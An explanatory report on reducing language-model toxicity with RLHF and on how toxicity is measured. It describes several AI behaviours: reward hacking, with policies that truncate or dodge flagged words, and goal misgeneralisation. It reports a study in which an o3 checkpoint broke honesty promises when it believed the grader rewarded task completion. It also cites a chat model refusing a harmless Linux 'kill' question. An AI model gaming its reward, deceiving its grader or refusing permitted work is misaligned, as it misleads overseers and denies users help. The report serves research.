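# Reducing toxicity in language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and testing what the models have learned

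## What toxicity, reward and learned objective mean

Toxic text is rude, disrespectful or hateful. Detoxifying a language model means making it less likely to write such text. Developers can block particular words, train the model further on cleaner text, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to increase a score that stands in for human judgment. RLHF can lower measured toxicity quickly and by a wide margin, but the drop can have several causes, some of which have little to do with civility.

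### How a language model comes to write abuse

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text to produce a continuation of the prompt. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield a different continuation on every run, so it is useful to know how often a model's continuations are toxic. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of each prompt, and detoxification by RLHF changes those probabilities.

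In pretraining, language models learn to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. A model with no other training, called a base model, continues a prompt in the style of its sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of a large base model prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with fragments of news, calendar facts and stray text from web pages. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

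Web text contains abuse, so a model trained to imitate it will sometimes produce abuse. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity detector over two collections of web text. It rated 4.3% of the documents in the training text of OpenAI's GPT-2 as toxic, and 2.1% of those in the other collection. They then gave five model configurations, from the GPT and CTRL families, the first halves of sentences taken from the web and drew 25 continuations of each. When the opening was harmless, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic ranged from 44% to 60%, and was 48% for GPT-2. If all harmless prompts carried equal risk, 48% would correspond to roughly one toxic continuation in forty. A casual trial could miss toxicity at that rate, but the rate is far too high for a product with many users.

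Many of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark, or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of", after which an obscenity is a fairly likely next word. Gehman and colleagues also showed that the training text affects how toxic a model's output is. Further pretraining on toxic documents raised GPT-2's figure from 48% to 77%, and further pretraining on non-toxic documents instead lowered it to 23%.

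### RLHF in outline

The standard recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Next, people compare two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and rate the quality of any new text with a single number. Finally, the policy writes continuations for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more probable. This last step repeats many times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

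Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to match particular example texts, token by token. RLHF scores a whole response and doesn't specify how the model should reach a higher score. Lambert counts this flexibility among the method's main advantages. It also creates a problem, because the score doesn't show why a response did well. The algorithm makes a high-scoring continuation more likely whether it was rewarded for being kind, bland or very short.

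Detoxification experiments usually take their reward from an existing toxicity classifier, a model that scores how toxic a text is, instead of collecting new human comparisons. The experimenters reverse the sign of the score so that low toxicity earns high reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes its classifier as standing "in place of human annotators". The human feedback in such an experiment therefore consists of the judgments used earlier to train the classifier, and no person grades the policy's own writing during training.

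### Three objectives that are easy to confuse

Suppose the baseline model, which has not yet had this training, sometimes continues the prompt "My new neighbour is" with an obscene insult. Suppose also that the classifier relies heavily on swearwords and slurs. Training against this classifier could produce any of the following models. The continuations are invented.

| Model after training | Continuation | Toxicity score | Goal that fits the behaviour |
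|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | "a retired nurse who grows tomatoes." | Low | Write useful text that people would not find toxic |
| Word-avoiding | "the sort who should go back where he came from." | Low | Leave out the words that raise the score |
| Truncating | "a. And" | Low | Stop before anything objectionable can appear |

The intended objective is what the developers want: text that people would not find toxic and that is still of some use. Only the courteous model meets it. The training reward is the number that the algorithm increases, which here is the classifier's score with its sign reversed. The three models earn about the same reward. The learned objective is the goal that best explains how the trained model behaves, and it is different for each model.

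Both bad rows have counterparts in practice. Bou and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a poorly estimated substitute for the classifier's reward. One test prompt was an angry complaint, with swearing, about white writers who profit from other people's pain. By the end of training, the model's entire continuation was "Edit. And". Lambert recalls an example of word-avoidance in chat models of 2023, which refused harmless requests because of single words. One declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, saying it could not help to harm living beings. It reacted to the word when its developers wanted it to react to the meaning. Lambert blames the developers' choice of training data and the deployment settings as well as the training method, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

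*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes the gap between what developers want and what they reward as a gap between an ideal specification, which the designer has in mind, and a design specification, which the designer implements. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the reward without serving the intended objective. Lambert uses the related term over-optimisation for runs in which the training score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model may score well on new examples too, because the fault is in the reward itself. The truncating model, for example, would get an excellent toxicity score even on prompts that were not in its training data.

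A model can learn the wrong objective even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin. The agent could still get through levels after the experimenters changed them, but it had not learned to go after the coin. The same could happen in detoxification. If perfect judges replaced the classifier, but the baseline model's only abuse on the training prompts was swearing, a model that merely stopped swearing would get full marks. Its politely worded contempt would appear only later, on other prompts. A model can therefore learn merely to avoid certain words because the judge is flawed or because the training prompts are too narrow, and a better judge fixes only the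 first problem.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there. The model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or want to reach it, so the definition can apply to a program that predicts tokens. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. This is true of the three models above if we look only at their scores, and we have to read their continuations to tell them apart.

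A large model may also learn to represent its grader and aim for the grader's approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically wherever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned copies of one model on invented documents with opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behavior. The model was a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. It broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of trials when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint of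 the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The models in most detoxification experiments are thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones and probably have no concept of a grader. If so, they would not count as reward-seekers under Højmark and colleagues' definition, however well their outputs scored with the classifier. The experimental design still applies to them, because telling two candidate goals apart requires testing the model in situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour.

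### Why researchers use detoxification as a testbed

A commercial assistant goes through many stages of training, and its developers often don't disclose the rewards, so outsiders have nothing to check their guesses about its learned objective against. In a detoxification experiment, the researchers choose the reward, so they can check a guess against it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Insights from the Inverse*, where they tried to reconstruct a model's reward from its outputs alone, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. They chose toxicity because reducing it is a basic aim of RLHF, it is a common safety benchmark, and public data exist for it.

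The experiments also take little labor and compute. A classifier can label any amount of text; Gehman and colleagues had at least 80 gigabytes to score, too much for human readers. The effect also shows up in very small models. Joselowitz and colleagues used models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and Bou and colleagues used models from 70 million to 8 billion. In Bou and colleagues' models of up to about a billion parameters, the share of toxic continuations on high-risk prompts fell from between 12% and 26% to 2% or less in most cases. Training runs of this size can be repeated, which matters because a single run may go wrong by chance. Failures are also often obvious to any reader, as with "Edit. And".

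Researchers still use this set-up as a small standard test of RLHF methods. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses one hate-speech detector as the reward and a different one to measure toxicity, so the reported improvement is not just a rise in the score the model was trained on. This is sensible, though both detectors may miss the same kinds of toxic text.

People disagree about what is toxic, partly because of who they are, so there is no single agreed version of the intended objective. Classifiers reproduce this disagreement and add their own errors. Gehman and colleagues point to earlier findings that detectors overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of plain statements such as "I'm a gay man". A policy optimised against such a detector could improve its toxicity score by learning to avoid mentioning gay men. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared human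 and classifier ratings after detoxification and found that they differed substantially for the texts the classifier scored as most toxic. It was therefore unclear whether lowering the score further would make the text less toxic to people.

The other limitation is model size. Joselowitz and colleagues expected their trained models to overfit because they used so little data and so few parameters, but accepted this to keep the setting controlled. Bou and colleagues list the small and medium scale of their models as one limit on how far their results generalize. A method that correctly identifies the goal of a 70-million-parameter model may fail on a larger model with far more ways to earn the same reward.

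Papers on reward recovery call the classifier's score the "ground-truth" reward. The score is the true reward in the sense that training raised it, but it only approximates what the developers wanted. A method that recovered it perfectly would also reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

A falling toxicity score cannot show that a model's learned objective is detoxification, because the courteous, word-avoiding and truncating models all produce one. A second classifier guards against the quirks of the first, but almost any toxicity classifier would pass "a. And". A fluency check would catch the truncating model but not the word-avoiding one. Distinguishing the word-avoiding model from the courteous one requires prompts on which their goals conflict. For example, a prompt could ask for exactly what a harasser shouted, where a useful answer has to contain the insult, or invite the model to sneer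 at the neighbour in clean language.

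## How toxicity in generated text is measured

Most published toxicity figures for language models come from the same four steps. Researchers choose prompts, sample continuations from the model, score each continuation with an automatic classifier, and combine the scores into one or two summary numbers. Each step involves choices, some of which can double or halve the result for the same model.

### From prompts to a single figure

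The usual method comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Because toxic sentences are rare, the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first halves as prompts, which gave them roughly 100,000 prompts averaging about twelve tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic by the standard threshold, a score of 0.5 or more.

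RealToxicityPrompts scored 25 continuations of each prompt, each at most 20 tokens long. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic prompts. Its toxicity probability was 48% on non-toxic prompts and 88% on toxic prompts.

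Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both describe something close to a worst case, so both rise with the number of continuations sampled. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of k continuations is toxic. If each continuation has a probability p of being toxic, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

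| Toxic share of single continuations | At least one toxic in 5 | At least one toxic in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

If a model produces toxic text 5% of the time and is sampled 25 times per prompt, it will produce at least one toxic output for 72% of prompts. Reducing the model's rate to 1%, a fifth of what it was, reduces this share only to 22%, about a third of what it was.

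The formula also assumes that every prompt carries the same risk, which is never true of real prompts. Suppose a tenth of the prompts lead to a toxic continuation half the time and the rest never do. The toxic share of single continuations is still 5%, but the toxicity probability, the share of prompts that yield at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws, is only about 10%, compared with 72% if every prompt carried the same risk. A reader who has only one of these two measures therefore cannot calculate the other.

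Papers that use the same prompts nevertheless report different aggregates. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes how HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, samples five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. HELM's main figure is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the classifier flags. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a large language model, instead gives the toxicity of continuations at each level of prompt toxicity. The baseline figures of 12% to 26% from Bou and colleagues are based on single continuations of high-risk prompts, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-2's 48%, which measures something different.

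Measured toxicity also depends on the task the model is given. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, ran five chat models on 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts items. When the models responded to toxic prompts in the usual way, Perspective flagged between 0.5% and 6% of the outputs. When the researchers asked for a summary of the same text, the share rose to between 18% and 24% for four of the models and fell slightly for Llama 2. Part of the rise probably comes from the task itself, since a faithful summary of an insult can hardly avoid repeating some of it. Still, the first set of results alone would suggest that all five models rarely produce toxic text.

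### Perspective API and what its score means

*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public introduction to Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also separately scores insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and a few other attributes, but most research on language models uses only the toxicity score.

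The classifier learned from crowd ratings. According to Gehman and colleagues, its training text came from comments on Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public data set of such ratings, has more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labeled for toxicity by several crowd workers. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a later release from Jigsaw that added the individual judgments of almost 9,000 raters, with three to ten raters for most comments. A model trained on such data predicts the probability that a reader will find a comment toxic. If seven of ten raters object to a comment, the training target is 0.7. A high score therefore means that many people would object to the comment, not necessarily that it is severe.

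Researchers disagree about whether the score can be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues read it that way because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that balanced set, then by Bayes' rule the same score means a chance of about 11% in a collection where only one text in twenty is toxic. This assumes that the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced set.

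Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of them it served as a baseline for other detectors, in 50 as a measure of online discussion, in 29 as a filter for training text and in 61 as a tool for evaluating language models. The other 18 were critiques. They found that many claims went further than the tool could support. Some papers set out to study hate speech or political incivility but measured it with the toxicity score and never mentioned the difference. One test they cite compared Perspective with human coding of incivility in tweets from the US Congress. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was no higher than 0.33 out of 1 at any threshold. Perspective's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions for rating its training data accepted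 either.

They also describe a loop in language model development. Developers removed text from their training corpora if Perspective flagged it. Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train detoxification methods, then used Perspective again to grade the results. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences in some dialect, the filter removes them, the model learns to write fewer of them, and the final score improves. Nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake. A detoxification experiment that uses one classifier as both reward and measure is a smaller version of the same loop.

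The survey is a position paper with no new test of the classifier, and it acknowledges a bias in its evidence. Perspective's failings are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own findings of bias, and Perspective's closed competitors may be no better.

### Scores that changed while the text stayed the same

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without giving users version numbers. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old texts in early 2023 to see how this had affected published results. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676. About 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. The dataset was designed to have 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the score range, but after rescoring, that quarter contained about 5,000.

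Rescoring also lowered the figures for models. In a summary of the work, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts dropped from 0.75 to 0.62 when the same continuations were scored again. The figure for UDDIA, a detoxification method that was only months old, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A paper that scored its own model in 2023 and copied a rival's figure from 2020 could have reported an improvement of this size even if its model was no less toxic than the rival's.

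Rankings changed as well, because HELM had scored its 37 models on different dates. Rescoring altered the toxic fraction of 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, with the least toxic model in first place, when its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Pozzobon and colleagues also found that some researchers rescored continuations but kept the old scores for sorting prompts into toxic and non-toxic. This makes models look less toxic than consistent scoring would, since many prompts in the old "toxic" group no longer count as toxic.

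These results show that the scores were unstable, but not which version was closer to human judgment, and it may well have been the later one. Comparisons within a single study are largely unaffected if all texts are scored at the same time. For comparisons between studies, Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring every text with the current version.

That remedy will soon be unavailable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with migration. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets so that later tools can be compared against them. The archive is useful for old benchmarks, but it will not include scores for text that new models generate after the service closes.

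### Open classifiers, moderation models and language models as judges

Researchers who need a replacement can choose among several kinds of tools, which differ in who decides what counts as toxic and whether anyone can repeat the measurement later.

| Measure | Source of its idea of toxicity | Can researchers fix the version? |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Jigsaw's crowd ratings | No |
| Detoxify, s-nlp RoBERTa classifier | Data from Jigsaw's public competitions | Yes, by keeping the weights |
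| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI's own thirteen categories | No, the model behind the service may change |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | A policy that the user writes into the prompt | Yes, with the weights and the prompt |
| General language model as judge | A definition that the user writes into the prompt | Only if the weights are public |

Detoxify is the most widely used open classifier. Because anyone can download it, a text scored today will get the same score in ten years, which removes the problem of drift. However, it still uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and according to its documentation it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. The s-nlp group's classifier, built on the older language model RoBERTa, was also trained on Jigsaw's English data. Moderation models such as Llama Guard let users supply their own definition, but studies that use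 different prompts then measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no existing classifier has both proper versioning and a clear statement of what it measures and where that stops applying.

Recent work mostly favours language models as judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked fifteen people to rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. They built 120 judges by combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. A judge's average rating typically differed from the human average by 0.16 points. The average ratings from the classifiers Perspective and Detoxify were 0.82 and 1.03 points below the human average, respectively.

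That comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because some of the gap comes from a difference in what the numbers mean. A classifier gives the probability that a text is toxic, which the researchers converted to the seven-point scale. A slightly rude sentence that hardly anyone would call toxic gets a probability near zero, and so a rating near 1, where a person might give it a 2 or a 3. The judges also made larger errors on individual sentences than their averages suggest, with 83% of the designs off by more than half a point per sentence. Changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Judges that rated from −3 to 3 were especially likely to rate too high, probably because they treated zero as "neutral".

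Detoxification experiments usually count toxic texts, so yes-or-no decisions matter more than ratings. Studies often measure agreement on these decisions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, gave eight language models Perspective's definition of toxicity and some extra rules, and compared the models' labels with human labels on 766 Reddit posts. Kappa ranged from 0.45 to 0.72.

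The models differed greatly in strictness. GPT-5-mini found 98% of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it flagged were harmless. GLM-4-32B found only 38%, and 73% of its flags were correct. Human annotators labeled 14.6% of the posts toxic. The published rates imply that GPT-5-mini would have flagged about 29% of the posts and GLM-4-32B about 8%, given the same instructions. If two papers used different judges, the difference in strictness could therefore be mistaken for a large reduction in toxicity.

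A high percentage of agreement can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini did well in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), where it agreed with people on 93.25% of 400 items and reached 98.7% accuracy on the English part of HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors. But a detector that called all 766 Reddit posts harmless would have been right 85% of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and it is much lower on difficult material. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) found an average kappa of 0.53 between a language model and three game researchers on 100 chat messages. Kappa between the researchers was 0.55, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

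Automatic tools often agree only weakly with one another. Gugg and colleagues ran four benchmark classifiers on the same outputs. On RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective and a RoBERTa classifier for implicit hate reached a kappa of 0.33, and the other pairs were close to zero. The near-zero values overstate the disagreement about toxicity, because one of the classifiers checks whether a model refused a request and another checks whether it carried out a harmful one. The 0.33 is more troubling because both tools in that pair are supposed to detect toxic language.

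Combining the answers of several judges can bring toxicity ratings closer to human ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three different models cut the deviation from human ratings by 35%. This only helps with errors that the judges don't share, because no vote can correct a mistake they all make. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) examined GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, all old models by now, on items with expert labels. On average, each caught about 60% of the toxic items. All three missed the same 14.2% of toxic items, compared with at most 6% if their errors had been independent. They also unanimously flagged 4.3% of the harmless items, where independent errors would have given well under 1%.

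### False alarms, missed hate and divided raters

Classifier errors affect some groups more than others. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, including Perspective and OpenAI's. In one experiment, they changed only the group mentioned in a neutral sentence. Replacing a majority-group term with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05, which suggests that the services react to particular words that often appear in abuse.

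The researchers also read a sample of the false alarms and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms and 6% of Perspective's. Counter-speech, in which someone quotes or answers an attack to oppose it, made up 6% to 9% across the services. Harmless uses of slurs were a particular problem for Perspective, making up 23% of its false alarms.

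Dialect, including African American English, accounted for between 1% and 7% of the false alarms. This figure depends on how much dialect the test data contain, and doesn't measure how likely a harmless sentence in African American English is to set off the classifier. Earlier work found that markers of the dialect correlate with hate labels in the training data, so a classifier can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of hate. Perspective can also treat languages differently. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that it overestimates the toxicity of German text.

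Toxicity classifiers tend to miss hate that doesn't use the usual vocabulary. For example, one sentence in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written text about minority groups, links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in a balanced sample from ToxiGen and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's service missed 33.2% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. But on HateXplain, a set of short and more explicit posts, Perspective missed 20.6% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless ones.

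Perspective missed many hateful sentences in ToxiGen partly because of the threshold. Given a random pair of one hateful and one harmless sentence, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences, but also flagged more harmless ones. Many papers on language models simply use a threshold of 0.5.

A classifier built for human comments may not work as well on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgments with Perspective's classifications and found agreement on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts. The samples are too small for that difference to be strong evidence, though the correlation with Perspective's score was also lower for the GPT-2 texts (0.65, compared with 0.83 for the web documents).

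All these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people disagree about toxicity more than about many other properties of text. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, agreement among raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (maximum 1), was 0.86 for whether a sentence was positive or negative and 0.68 for how toxic it was. Zhang and colleagues used three annotators who had long experience with toxic text and shared a set of rules. Their kappa on posts from communities that argue about AI was 0.69 before discussion, about the same as the best language model's agreement with the final labels.

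Some of this disagreement reflects who the raters are. Research listed on Perspective API's site found that raters' identity has a statistically significant effect on their toxicity labels for comments about identity. Averaging the labels hides this effect. If most of the raters are not gay, a remark that most gay readers but few others would find insulting gets a low score. Hartmann and colleagues want classifiers to report such disagreement. Perspective's users could not examine it because Jigsaw never documented who had rated the training data.

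Errors of this size matter most when a model already produces little toxic text. If 1% of a model's continuations are toxic, a classifier with Perspective's error rates on ToxiGen would catch about a quarter of them and flag 1.2% of the harmless ones, for a measured rate of 1.4%. About five in six of the flagged continuations would be harmless. If further training then removed every toxic continuation, the measured rate would fall only to 1.2%. The error rates on ordinary continuations will be different, since ToxiGen consists of sentences about minority groups. But at measured rates of 1% or 2%, which are common after detoxification, researchers have to read the flagged texts and a sample of the unflagged ones to know whether the model has become less toxic or has only changed its vocabulary.

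## How reinforcement learning lowers toxicity

RLHF lowers a model's toxicity by training it to increase a single number, the reward. The formula for the reward determines which continuations become more common, which disappear and which stay as common as before.

### The objective

Bou and colleagues use the standard form. For a policy π, a baseline model π_B, a prompt p and a continuation o, training maximises

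J(π) = E[R(o)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_B)

E[R(o)] is the average reward of the policy's continuations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the baseline model. It is the average of log(π(o|p) / π_B(o|p)) over the policy's continuations and is zero when the two models are identical. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

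Without this KL penalty, the best policy would answer every prompt with whatever text has the lowest toxicity score. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the penalty as a safeguard against incoherent text that exploits flaws in the reward.

Training programs usually apply the penalty token by token. If the baseline model gave a token a probability of 10% and the policy now gives it 20%, the penalty for writing that token is β times log 2, or about 0.69β. A token that has become less likely gets a small negative penalty, which adds to the reward. Summed over each whole continuation, these penalties average out to β times the KL divergence.

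### One update of PPO

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One update has four steps.

1. Sample. The policy writes continuations for a batch of prompts.
2. Score. The classifier or reward model scores each finished continuation, and the program subtracts the KL charges.
3. Compare with expectation. A second network, the value model, predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. If it predicted 0.6 and the continuation earned 0.9, the tokens involved get credit for the extra 0.3, which is called the advantage.
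4. Adjust within a limit. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction, commonly 20%, changing it further in the same direction brings no more gain in that update. A token at 10% therefore has no reason to go beyond 12%.

Because of the third step, PPO compares each continuation with what was expected after that prompt. After a vicious prompt, a mildly rude continuation may be better than expected, and PPO will then make it more likely.

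The limit in the fourth step applies to each update separately, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the baseline model. Only the KL penalty accounts for the total distance.

### The policy that training aims for

The objective has an exact solution. The policy with the highest possible J is

π*(o|p) = π_B(o|p) · exp(R(o)/β) / Z(p)

where Z(p) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt p add up to one. To see why, substitute the formula for π* into the objective, which becomes J(π) = β log Z(p) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second can only subtract, and it subtracts nothing when π equals π*.

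The ideal policy multiplies each continuation's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose 20% of the baseline model's continuations are toxic, and a classifier gives toxic continuations a score of 1 and all others 0. Suppose also that the reward is the negative of this score.

| β | Toxic share under the ideal policy | KL divergence from the baseline |
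|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.22 |

A smaller β removes more toxicity, but the divergence levels off at −log(0.8), or about 0.22, which is the divergence produced by removing the toxic fifth of the output and changing nothing else. If a real run ends with a much larger divergence, the training has probably changed more than toxicity, although prompts with a very high risk of toxicity also require a larger divergence.

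The formula also implies that two continuations with the same reward keep their relative probabilities under the ideal policy. Training toward it therefore doesn't make a courteous sentence more likely relative to a contemptuous one if the classifier scores both as 0. Both become more common as toxic text becomes rarer. If 4% of the baseline's continuations were politely worded contempt, removing the toxic fifth would raise that share to 5%.

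Real classifiers give graded scores, and a very small β magnifies slight differences between them. At β = 0.01, if one continuation scores 0.05 lower than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e^5, or about 148. This is one way bland or broken text can displace ordinary, nontoxic sentences.

### Rewards from human comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early use of RLHF for toxicity. The team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using a reward based on people's rankings of model outputs rather than on a toxicity classifier. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

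The effect on toxicity was more modest and depended on the prompt. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) summarises it as a small improvement over GPT-3. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but not without that request. When prompted to be toxic, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. The model had mostly learned from the rankings to follow instructions, including instructions to be respectful or toxic.

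For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful of two responses at every turn. In a separate task, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. A preference model trained on such choices gives each response a single score that combines toxicity with other qualities people care about.

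General preference data can make a model more toxic at first. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tracked models through successive stages of training on such data. Supervised fine-tuning on the responses people had chosen raised toxicity, because some of those responses were toxic. Training on comparisons between chosen and rejected responses then lowered it, because the rejected response was usually the more toxic one.

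Other developers replace the human judges with a language model. *HRLAIF* (2024) tested two versions of this approach on 6,500 hostile prompts about minority groups. A classifier rated 1.84% of the responses as toxic before reinforcement learning. After 360 steps, the rate was 0.76% for the basic version and 0.61% for the improved one. With one response per prompt, the two versions differ by about ten responses, which is weak evidence that the improved version is less toxic, given how often classifiers make mistakes.

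### Rewards from a toxicity classifier

Much of what the literature calls RLHF detoxification relies on a classifier trained on old labels instead of new human feedback. Those labels often describe comments that people wrote online, whereas InstructGPT's raters at least compared text written by language models.

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used Perspective both as the reward and to measure toxicity. Their method, also called Quark, samples continuations from the model, sorts them by score into five equal groups and gives each group a label. The model then learns to imitate each group's continuations when it sees that group's label, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. In use, it always receives the label of the least toxic group. It can still write toxic text, because training also taught it to imitate the most toxic group when given that group's label.

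Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic ones. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 52% for the original model, 4.4% after PPO and 3.5% after Quark. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, the share of continuations that were toxic would have fallen from 2.9% to 0.14% with Quark. On prompts for short stories, which were not used in training, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 61% to 4.8% with PPO and 1.8% with Quark.

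Some of the fall in toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts may be an artefact of changes to the Perspective classifier. Lu and colleagues copied the figure for the original GPT-2 from a 2021 paper but scored their own models between January and May 2022, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) tested GPT-2 Large on the same benchmark and reported a toxicity probability of 25%, less than half the older figure. Changes to the classifier probably explain much of that gap. A drop from 25% to 4% would still be large.

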